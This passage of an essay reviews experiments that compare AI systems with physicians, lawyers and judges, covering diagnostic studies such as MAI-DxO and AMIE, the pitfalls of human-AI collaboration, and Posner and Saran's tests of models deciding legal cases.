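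Graders seem to need experts' standards to begin with. In the news reporting trial in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, AI judges built on experts' reasoning did much better on source quality than leading models without it. Rewriting those models' instructions did not close the gap.

### Who controls expertise upstream

In these cases, expertise has mostly shifted from decisions about patients to the data and criteria behind many later decisions. A dermatologist who writes one criterion about moles may influence more advice than she could give in a lifetime of appointments. But she never meets the people who receive that advice, so she won't hear from a man who couldn't get to a clinic to have his mole checked.

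A physician working for OpenAI also has less control over her work than a doctor in a clinic. The radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study could change a label, test a tool on their own patients and reject it. OpenAI's physicians write criteria and rate answers, while the company decides whom to recruit, which cases to include and when to release the product. OpenAI picked the cases in *HealthBench Professional* partly because they were difficult for its own leading models. Choosing hard cases is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and it probably makes the company's scores lower than a random selection would. A rural hospital choosing its own cases might care more about what the assistant advises when the nearest specialist is three hours away.

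*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that a company cannot credibly evaluate its own products, and proposes independent panels of experts. When the experts on a panel can't settle a disagreement, a larger group would consider it and, if necessary, take a majority vote. The panels would publish their standards but keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train for them. Some of the people behind the proposal work at Forum AI, a company that does this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in it too. Secrecy would also make the tests harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders could discover how much the choice of grader changed HealthBench scores because OpenAI had made that test public.

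Some experts help build professional AI without being asked. When a senior lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, her correction can become training data. She may get nothing for it, whereas a physician hired by an AI company to review answers can ask for a fee. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) estimates that workers on a typical team paid 93 percent of the cost of building the skills that the AI tool now replaces, while their employer pays only for a subscription. This estimate is a calculation, and Catrinescu has no measurement of how fast corrections improve the AI's abilities.

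Developers might eventually need fewer of these experts, since AI can both draft and apply rubrics. To test this, they could train one model on rubrics that doctors wrote and another on rubrics that AI wrote, then compare how patients fare.

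## Experiments in medicine: doctors, AI and the two together

In several experiments published in 2026, AI working alone diagnosed patients from written records more accurately than doctors did. Results have been less consistent when doctors use AI. It usually improves their answers, but in some studies the doctors made the AI's answers worse.

### AI and doctors on the same written cases

The widest gap between AI and doctors appeared in a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and decide what to ask or test next. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 80.3 percent of 325 cases from emergency admission records.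 General physicians averaged 36.1 and 46.8 percent, respectively.

In the test described in *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), a doctor or AI starts with a short summary, such as a man of 50 with a fever and a swollen knee, and then asks questions or orders tests. A second AI looks up each answer in the patient's case report, and invents a realistic result if the report has none for a test. When the doctor or AI settles on a diagnosis, a third AI scores it from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

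This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). The researchers also added up the cost of the tests, and MAI-DxO's tests cost less than the doctors'. But nobody knows what the real patient's tests would have shown in place of the invented results.

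Microsoft has made the comparison fairer since it announced the system in 2025. Mikhail (2025) reported in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* that the system was four times as accurate as doctors. Margondai and colleagues point out that the 21 doctors in that version averaged 20 percent but could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Park (2026) reports in iNews24's *Better than doctors* that doctors in the published version scored 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and the internet, which is still 47 points below the system's score.

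Park also reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, neither of which the study tested. A family doctor who can't name a rare disease but sends the patient to the right specialist has done her job, yet her answer would count as wrong in this test. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO beats generalists working alone, which is seldom how they handle such cases.

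MAI-DxO's simulated panel of doctors may matter less than the model it runs on. Syzov (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI surpasses doctors' diagnosis in difficult cases* that the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger models.

A comparison using more ordinary cases suggests something similar. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested physicians, four general models and the clinical AI system Doctorina on about 150 primary-care cases. It scored their plans for tests and initial treatment on a 0-to-100 scale that the researchers call exploratory.

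| | Plan for tests | Plan for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Doctorina, a system designed for medicine, had no measurable advantage over Opus, the best general model. But the choice of model mattered a great deal, since Gemini's treatment plans scored barely higher than the physicians'. About 21 percent of the physicians' cases were rated poor or very poor, compared with about 5 percent of Opus's. This difference may matter more to patients than the averages, because a bad plan can do more harm than an excellent plan does good.

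Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston compared diagnoses by an AI model and by physicians, using the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they graded the diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. The model was o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and there were 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent. The difference is about nine patients, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain, but the model was already old when the study came out.

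Older models did worse on real records. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 emergency visits to test whether models could decide which patients needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. GPT-4-turbo was 8 percent less accurate than a junior hospital doctor, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 24 percent less accurate.

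The gap also depends on how hard the cases are, because AI has little room to improve on doctors who already get nine in ten right. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, doctors correctly diagnosed 92 percent of the cases and several versions of ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 97 to 99 percent, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that the AI was better.

### AMIE, from actors to real patients

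Google built AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, to interview patients by text and diagnose them. In the first large test, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and chatted with either AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, including empathy. But few doctors are used to consulting by text chat, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

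A later version of AMIE works under a doctor's oversight. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025), it was barred from giving patients individual medical advice. It interviewed the patient, drafted a diagnosis and a plan, and sent them to a doctor to edit and approve. In 60 acted scenarios, its interviews and drafts were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same rule, and the final decisions were better too. The researchers warned that the comparison probably underestimated the clinicians, because they don't normally work under such a rule.

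*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tried AMIE on 100 real patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston primary-care clinic. Up to five days before the visit, each patient chatted with AMIE while a doctor watched the screen by video call. AMIE asked about the symptoms, summarised what it had understood, invited corrections and suggested diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The transcript then went to the doctor or nurse practitioner due to see the patient.

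Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had included it somewhere in its list in 90 percent of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75 percent. Three clinicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing which came from AMIE. They found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

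AMIE came impressively close to the doctors without examining anyone, but the comparison was not independent, because the doctors had AMIE's suggestions before they made their own diagnoses. The suggestions could have improved the doctors' answers. They could also have improved AMIE's apparent accuracy, because the final diagnosis came from the patients' charts and AMIE's list may have influenced what doctors wrote there. With the sepsis model, doctors influenced the software's data instead, which made the model look better than it was.

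No supervising doctor had to stop a conversation. That is reassuring, but if 3 percent of such conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and patients had to speak English and use a computer instead of a phone. The patients whom AI might help most, such as those without a regular doctor, could not take part.

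AMIE's base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no extra medical training for this study. But clinicians had shaped its instructions through extensive feedback, so they influenced how it questioned patients, although none of them wrote the questions.

### When doctors use the AI

Doctors know things about patients that AI does not, which is a reason to expect a doctor with AI to do better than either alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested this with fifty American doctors, who worked through written cases. Half of the doctors had GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders gave points for reasoning as well as for the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers wrote, scored about 92 percent.

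In an earlier Google experiment with 302 published cases, AI helped clinicians more. They listed the right diagnosis among their ten best guesses in about 52 percent of cases with the model's help and 44 percent with a search engine. The model's own list included the right diagnosis in 59 percent of cases, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it.

### How overriding a good AI can lower accuracy

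A doctor can be good at noticing an AI's mistakes and still make its results worse. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides it in 15. The AI is wrong in 6 of those 15, and she finds the correct answer in 5 of the 6. The AI is right in the other 9, so she replaces 9 correct answers with wrong ones. That leaves 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 correct.

She overrode 6 of the AI's 10 mistakes and only 9 of its 90 correct answers. She was therefore six times as likely to override a mistake as a correct answer, which shows real skill. But because the AI gave nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones, even a small rate of unnecessary overrides introduced more errors than she corrected.

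The same doctor would have helped a weaker AI:

| | AI right in 90 of 100 | AI right in 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's mistakes she overrides** | 6 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| **Mistakes she corrects** | 5 | 15 |
| **Correct answers she spoils** | 9 of 90 | 7 of 70 |
| **Cases right in the end** | 86 | 78 |

Overrides raise accuracy if they correct more answers than they spoil. Let w be the share of her overrides in which the AI was wrong, and c the share of those in which her own answer is right. Her overrides help when

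wc > 1 − w, or equivalently w > 1 / (1 + c)

On a yes-or-no question, c is 1, because when she overrides a wrong answer, hers must be right. She therefore needs to be right in more than half of her overrides, as in Millar and Kerr's example of the robot and the doctor. With an open-ended diagnosis, she and the AI can both be wrong. In the example c is 5/6, so the AI would have to be wrong in more than 6/11 of her overrides, or about 55 percent, but it was wrong in only 40 percent.

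This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the five AI mistakes she corrected were missed heart attacks, and the nine she introduced led only to unnecessary blood tests, her 86 would be much better than the AI's 90. A hospital deciding whether to restrict overrides should find out what kinds of mistakes its doctors correct, as well as how many.

### Ignoring AI that is right and trusting AI that is wrong

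*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) examined why radiologists override AI when they shouldn't. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, and sometimes with the patient's medical history. The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the history did. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

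The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, which is odds of 1 to 4. A shadow on the image multiplies the odds by four, so they become 4 to 4, or a 50 percent chance. The AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow. If the radiologist counts that estimate as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 4, and wrongly concludes that the chance is 80 percent.

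But if the AI has detected something she missed, she should update her estimate, and giving the AI too little weight leads to the opposite error. To combine the estimates correctly, she would need to know how much of the AI's evidence she had already seen, and she can't work that out from its percentage. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and few to both. In the cases that went to the AI, it would replace the radiologist even though one was available.

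Doctors can also trust AI too much and accept its output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

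Warning doctors to be sceptical of AI might prevent some automation bias, but it might also make them override more correct answers, so the two problems are hard to fix together. Doctors need a way to tell which answers to doubt. This depends partly on the AI, since a system that sounds equally sure of every answer gives them little help in deciding.

### Whether combinations work in general

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, and worse when it was the AI, which fits the example of the doctor who helped the weaker AI and harmed the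 stronger one. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

As Margondai and colleagues note, most of these experiments used simple systems that predated today's language models, and the results varied widely. By the usual measure, nearly 98 percent of the variation between experiments reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average result is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital.

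Which comparison matters also depends on the decision. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital should ask whether AI improves the doctor's performance, which it usually does. A regulator deciding whether AI may work alone should also ask whether adding a doctor improves on the AI alone. Companies selling AI assistants tend to cite the first comparison and advocates of replacing doctors the second, and the same data can support both.

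Some later trials have had better results than the 2024 one. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about treatment and follow-up rather than diagnosis. The doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from thinking more.

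*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested a structured exchange between doctors and AI. Doctor and AI each made a diagnosis, and then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. The 70 clinicians scored 85 percent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 percent using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly better than the combinations. Doctors gained much more from this exchange than those in the 2024 trial gained from an open chat window, but there was still no evidence that they improved on the AI.

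Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making their diagnoses more accurate. A clinic with a long waiting list might still buy the software for the time it saves.

### Patients who consult AI without a doctor

The Susskinds' hope that technology will spread expertise depends on whether ordinary people can use it. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help, for example from a family doctor or an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

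When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, and were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek help. Participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model suggested several conditions, they often picked the wrong one. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

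This is strong evidence that we can't use a model's exam score to judge how well patients will do with it. It is weaker evidence about current AI, because the models date from 2024. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and a person who actually had the worst headache of her life might not forget to mention that it began suddenly.

AMIE's results suggest that part of the problem is who leads the conversation. Bean's participants had to decide what to tell the model, while AMIE asked the questions, so the Boston patients didn't need to know which symptoms mattered. But the two studies are hard to compare directly, because AMIE got credit if the right diagnosis was anywhere in its list, while Bean's participants had to choose from what the model told them. A patient whose list includes both a migraine and a bleed on the brain still has to decide whether to call an ambulance.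 The Boston patients had a doctor's appointment to settle such questions.

### Will patients accept it?

Patients may refuse medical AI even if it is accurate. Longoni and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered university students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40 percent signed up when a person would do the assessment, and about 27 percent when a computer would. In other experiments, people resisted AI even when they knew it was as accurate as a doctor. They mainly worried that a machine would treat them as an average case and miss what was different about them, a concern the researchers called uniqueness neglect.

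This worry is close to Pasquale's objection that professionals should respond to the person in front of them. People objected less when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the individual, and when a doctor kept the final decision. Their objections were based on how they expected AI to treat them, and those expectations may have changed now that so many people have used it. In Brodeur and colleagues' clinic study, patients' attitudes to AI improved after they had talked to AMIE. But these patients were paid volunteers, and people who distrusted AI may have refused to take part.

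Patients may accept AI in a supervising role more readily than doctors do. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being scanned for a blood clot in the leg, and showed them a video of an ultrasound technician at work. In one version the technician consulted reference material, in another he asked an AI for help, and in a third an AI watched continuously and corrected him if necessary. Each version existed with and without a mistake, but the scan always turned out well.

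Viewers rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored him automatically than in either of the other versions. They still held his mistakes against him after the AI had corrected them, as in the earlier study of human advisers. So patients may like having an AI check their technician but still blame him for the mistakes it catches. A technician might reasonably prefer to ask for help privately.

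These ratings measure only how skilled the technician seemed to viewers. They thought he was more skilled when software monitored him, although the monitoring did not change his skill. A hospital could therefore make its staff look more expert by adding a monitor that rarely caught anything.

### What written cases leave out

Most of these experiments use vignettes, written descriptions of patients that contain the facts a solver needs. For example, someone has already felt the patient's abdomen, noticed that she was confused and decided that her recent trip matters. Even the real emergency records given to o1-preview contained only what staff had chosen to write down. Microsoft's test lets the solver choose the questions, but the answers still come from a report that doctors wrote after investigating the patient.

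Published cases are also unusual by design. Suppose a system recognises a rare disease in 83 of every 100 patients who have it, and wrongly suggests it for 2 of every 100 who don't. If 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have the disease, the system will find about 8 of them and raise about 200 false alarms. A test of only patients with serious or unusual diseases can't reveal those false alarms, each of which might lead to a scan, a biopsy or weeks of worry.

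Vignettes also give doctors little reason to behave as they do at work. No patient will die if the doctor is wrong, no one will sue over ignoring the AI, and no other patients are waiting. At work, fear of a lawsuit could make doctors accept more of an AI's suggestions than they do in an experiment, or order more tests to protect themselves. A doctor who sees forty patients a day might stop checking suggestions that she would examine carefully in a trial with six cases.

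Finally, a correct diagnosis only helps if it leads to useful care. The Boston doctors' more practical treatment plans might have mattered more to patients than a longer list of possible diagnoses, since a patient who can't afford a drug or get to a hospital for a scan may go untreated. To learn whether AI helps patients, researchers have to follow real patients after it has influenced their care, as they have done in mammography screening and in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. For MAI-DxO, Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to begin in the emergency waiting room, where the system will help decide which patients to see first.

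## Experiments in law: lawyers, judges and AI

A written test covers more of a lawyer's job than of a doctor's, because contracts are already text, while someone has to describe a swollen knee in words before an AI can assess it. Researchers have therefore found it fairly easy to give lawyers and AI the same tasks. AI has often done better, though how much that means depends on who the lawyers were.

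### AI and lawyers on the same tasks

In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) tested five models from early 2024 on a dispute about an insect in a restaurant drink. The models and a human lawyer each summarised the case, drafted a complaint, advised the customer, looked for relevant past cases and wrote a judgment. Law students rated the results without knowing who had written what. They rated the lawyer below every model for the summary and the advice. For the complaint, they rated Claude 3 highest, with the lawyer close behind.

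The study used only one lawyer, who had a year's experience, so it compares AI with a beginner. The students may also have favoured longer summaries. They criticised the lawyer's summary as too brief, but a busy judge might have preferred a short one.

The lawyer was clearly better than the models at finding past cases, because every case the models cited was either invented or irrelevant to the facts. Yet one student praised Claude 3's draft judgment because it "accurately recalls case law". A rater who doesn't check the citations can easily give a high mark to a document that would get a lawyer into trouble.

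The first Vals Legal AI Report, published by the company Vals AI in February 2025, compared legal software with a larger group of lawyers, who came from a legal services company. The best product scored 94.8 percent at answering questions about documents, well above the lawyers. The lawyers were better at redlining, which means marking proposed changes on a draft contract. In a second report that October, four AI products scored 74 to 78 percent on legal research questions and the lawyers scored 69 percent. Both reports are more than a year old, and the software has improved since.

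Results can change greatly depending on which people the AI is compared with. GPT-4 became famous for passing the American bar exam, but Hemrajani cites a reanalysis by Martinez in which its essays fell to the 15th percentile against a different set of test-takers. The strongest group of human experts was the law professors in a study by Nyarko and colleagues, which Posner and Saran (2026) describe in *Judge AI*. The professors compared answers to the kind of question a student might ask about contract law during office hours, and preferred an AI's answers to those of other professors. Explaining contract law to a student is, however, very different from negotiating a contract.

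### What AI adds to a lawyer's work

Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal assignments, some without AI and some with either OpenAI's o1-preview or Vincent AI, legal software that looks up sources before it answers. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that the tools raised productivity by about 30 percent to more than 100 percent on tasks such as drafting letters and analysing complaints.

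Both tools also improved the quality of the work. Students using o1-preview analysed problems in more depth but handed in some invented material. Students using Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as students who had no AI. Vincent AI looks up sources, which seems to have prevented much of the problem, although a real case can still be the wrong one to cite.

These gains are much larger than the ones doctors got from GPT-4 in the 2024 diagnosis trial. But the participants were students, who have more to gain than a partner who already writes a good complaint quickly. Lawyers must also spend some of the time they save checking the AI's work. If a lawyer saves two hours on a brief with twenty citations but needs five minutes to check each one, the net saving is only twenty minutes. Some lawyers evidently skip the checking, since courts have punished lawyers for filings that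 cite invented cases.

### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested AI as a judge. They gave models two cases that other researchers had already given to American federal judges.

The first was an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping an army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether he was guilty only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave the case to 31 judges and varied two things:

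- **The precedent.** Some judges received an earlier ruling that such direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. Others received a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversal.
- **The defendant.** He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The judges were free to depart from the precedent because it was persuasive, not binding. The defendant's attitude after the war was supposed to be irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant, but Spamann and Klöhn detected a large effect of the defendant on the judges and no effect of the precedent.

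Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. They compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had later tested. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change in the case papers altered the chance of upholding the conviction, according to their simplest statistical model.

| | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
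|---|---|---|---|
| **Precedent supports reversal, not conviction** | +15 | −32 | −22 |
| **Defendant is unsympathetic, not sympathetic** | +35 | +1 | −6 |

A decision-maker who followed precedent would have a negative number in the top row, and one who ignored the defendant's character would have a zero in the bottom row. GPT-4o and the students come close to this pattern. The judges' 15 points in the top row are in the opposite direction from what following precedent would produce, but could be due to chance.

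GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o's decisions never contradicted its reasons, but in three cases a judge reversed the conviction after giving reasons that pointed towards upholding it. These may have been slips under a one-hour time limit.

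Each version of the case had only a handful of judges, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 100 GPT-4o runs are more like asking one person the same question repeatedly than asking 100 judges. GPT-4o also couldn't read the whole file, because the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, so it worked from its own summaries. And a judge might argue that remorse was relevant after all, as a clue to what the defendant had intended during the war.

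Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. Yet with this instruction, which was not about precedent, the precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions. GPT-4o therefore followed precedent less reliably than the main result suggests.

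### The 2026 follow-up

Posner and Saran chose a routine case for their second experiment because few judges see a war crimes case. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, while Kansas law at the time limited her to $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

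Klerman and Spamann (2024) had given this case to 61 federal judges, telling some that they sat in Wyoming and others in South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the judge must decide which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and apply its law. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which of two states the friends lived in, always placing the accident in the other, and which friend was more sympathetic.

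In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the state that Klerman and Spamann considered legally correct. The judges did so 52 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. They followed Wyoming's rule in about 77 percent of cases and South Dakota's standard in fewer than half. Sympathy had no clear effect on GPT-5's choices or, this time, on the judges'.

Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures were mistakes. South Dakota's standard tells a court to consider where the injury happened, where the driver was careless, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and all the medical treatment were there, and the friends' shared home in Nebraska seemed trivial by comparison. Other lawyers could reasonably defend that decision. The 100 percent score under South Dakota's standard therefore partly measures agreement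 with the people who designed the experiment.

The Wyoming result is harder to explain away because the rule gives judges no discretion, yet nearly a quarter of them did not follow it. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real court, but GPT-5 made no such mistakes.

Other models' scores varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 only 50. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Testing it only on the South Dakota cases would have made it look perfect.

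### Does the model follow the law better or judge worse?

On one reading of these experiments, AI applies the law even when it leads to an unwelcome result, as judges promise to do but often don't. The judges in the car case seem to have disliked the Kansas limit. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although by Klerman and Spamann's reading the law required it in 46 percent. Where South Dakota's standard pointed to the limit, only about a quarter of the judges applied it. If real courts behaved this way, three out of four women with the same injuries would receive $750,000 and the fourth $250,000, depending on the judge. Litigants couldn't appeal on the ground that the judge disliked the limit if the judge never mentioned it.

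The other reading comes from legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should consider the consequences of a ruling as well as the rules. On this view, experienced judges know that a rule can produce an injustice nobody intended, and they use whatever discretion they have to avoid it. Posner points out that AI resembled the law students, and he has asked an audience whether they would want law students as judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes the judges' departures from strict rules as "essential features" of judging.

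The resemblance to students is weaker evidence than it seems, because experience can teach bad habits as well as wisdom. The two cases also involve different departures from the law. A judge could publicly defend the principle that injured people deserve full compensation, and would apply it to likeable and unlikeable victims alike. The judge would find it harder to defend upholding one man's conviction and reversing another's because the second man was nicer afterwards.

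Changing a law is also different from quietly avoiding it. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit because it violated the right to a jury trial. The court published its reasons, and the ruling applied to everybody. A trial judge who chooses Nebraska law to spare one woman leaves the limit in place for the next one. The realists' best argument is about decisions like the Kansas court's, but these experiments did not test whether AI would make them, because nobody asked GPT-5 whether the limit was constitutional.

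AI's strictness may also depend on its instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. The humans balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

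If later models behave the same way, whoever writes the instructions will have far more influence than any single judge. A justice ministry could move every court in the country from strict law to open-ended fairness by changing one sentence in the instructions. Human judges can't be redirected so easily, which frustrates governments but protects litigants from them. Variety among judges also helps when nobody knows the right answer, because higher courts can compare several approaches before choosing one. A single model would give them only one approach, and any mistake in it would affect every case.

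### Why legal work is hard to score

Few legal disputes have an independent test of who was right, such as the biopsy that can show a dermatologist was wrong about a mole. In October 2025 the UNC School of Law had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as jurors in a mock robbery trial based on a real juvenile case. A judge had convicted the real defendant and an appeals court had upheld the conviction, but all three chatbots voted to acquit. One mock trial can't show whether the judge or the chatbots were right.

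Researchers often deal with this by treating the experts' average as the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences chosen by AI models with the average of judges' sentences, and every model was closer to that average than the judges were. This result is useful to anyone who thinks a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. But suppose three judges impose sentences of two, three and seven years, and a model imposes four and a half. The average is four years, so the model is closer to it than any of the judges. If the just sentence was two years, one judge was exactly right and the model's sentence was two and a half years too long. Averaging evens out the quirks of individual judges but keeps any bias they share. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence.

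A lawyer's work is also hard to score because an opponent reacts to it. The tenant whose landlord has offered her £4,000 might use AI to write a reply demanding £10,000. Other lawyers might rate the letter highly for its clarity and use of the law, but the landlord could either raise his offer to £6,000 or withdraw it and hire a better lawyer. If he has the same AI, the two sides' gains may cancel out. Medicine mostly lacks this problem, since a blood-pressure drug works just as well for a patient if her neighbour takes it too.

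Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, came closer to testing AI against live questioning. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an "above-average" advocate there. His opinion carries weight because he knew the case as well as anyone. But the justices had asked those questions in response to his answers, so they couldn't press Claude on weak points in its own. Being pressed in this way is much of what makes oral argument difficult.

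A judge's ruling also has effects beyond the individual case that no score for that case can capture. When a higher court rules on which state's law covers a car accident, other courts follow it, insurers change their premiums and lawyers advise their clients differently. The result might be fair to the injured woman but rest on a principle that causes confusion for years. Evaluating the ruling properly would require examining later cases, and lawyers would still disagree about whether the principle was a good one.

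Some judges have used AI to answer a seemingly simpler question, what a word ordinarily means. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters hope this will make interpretation more objective. Pruss and Allen reject that hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, and Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

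One reason for caution is that a model's answer may depend on how the judge words the question. A judge who rephrases the question until she likes the answer has not made her decision more objective. Posner and Saran also cite a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models picked the winners of hypothetical legal disputes. Some models changed their answers to as many as half of the questions when asked again in exactly the same words. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and GPT-5's perfect consistency in the car case suggests that this problem has become much smaller, but models could still be sensitive to wording.

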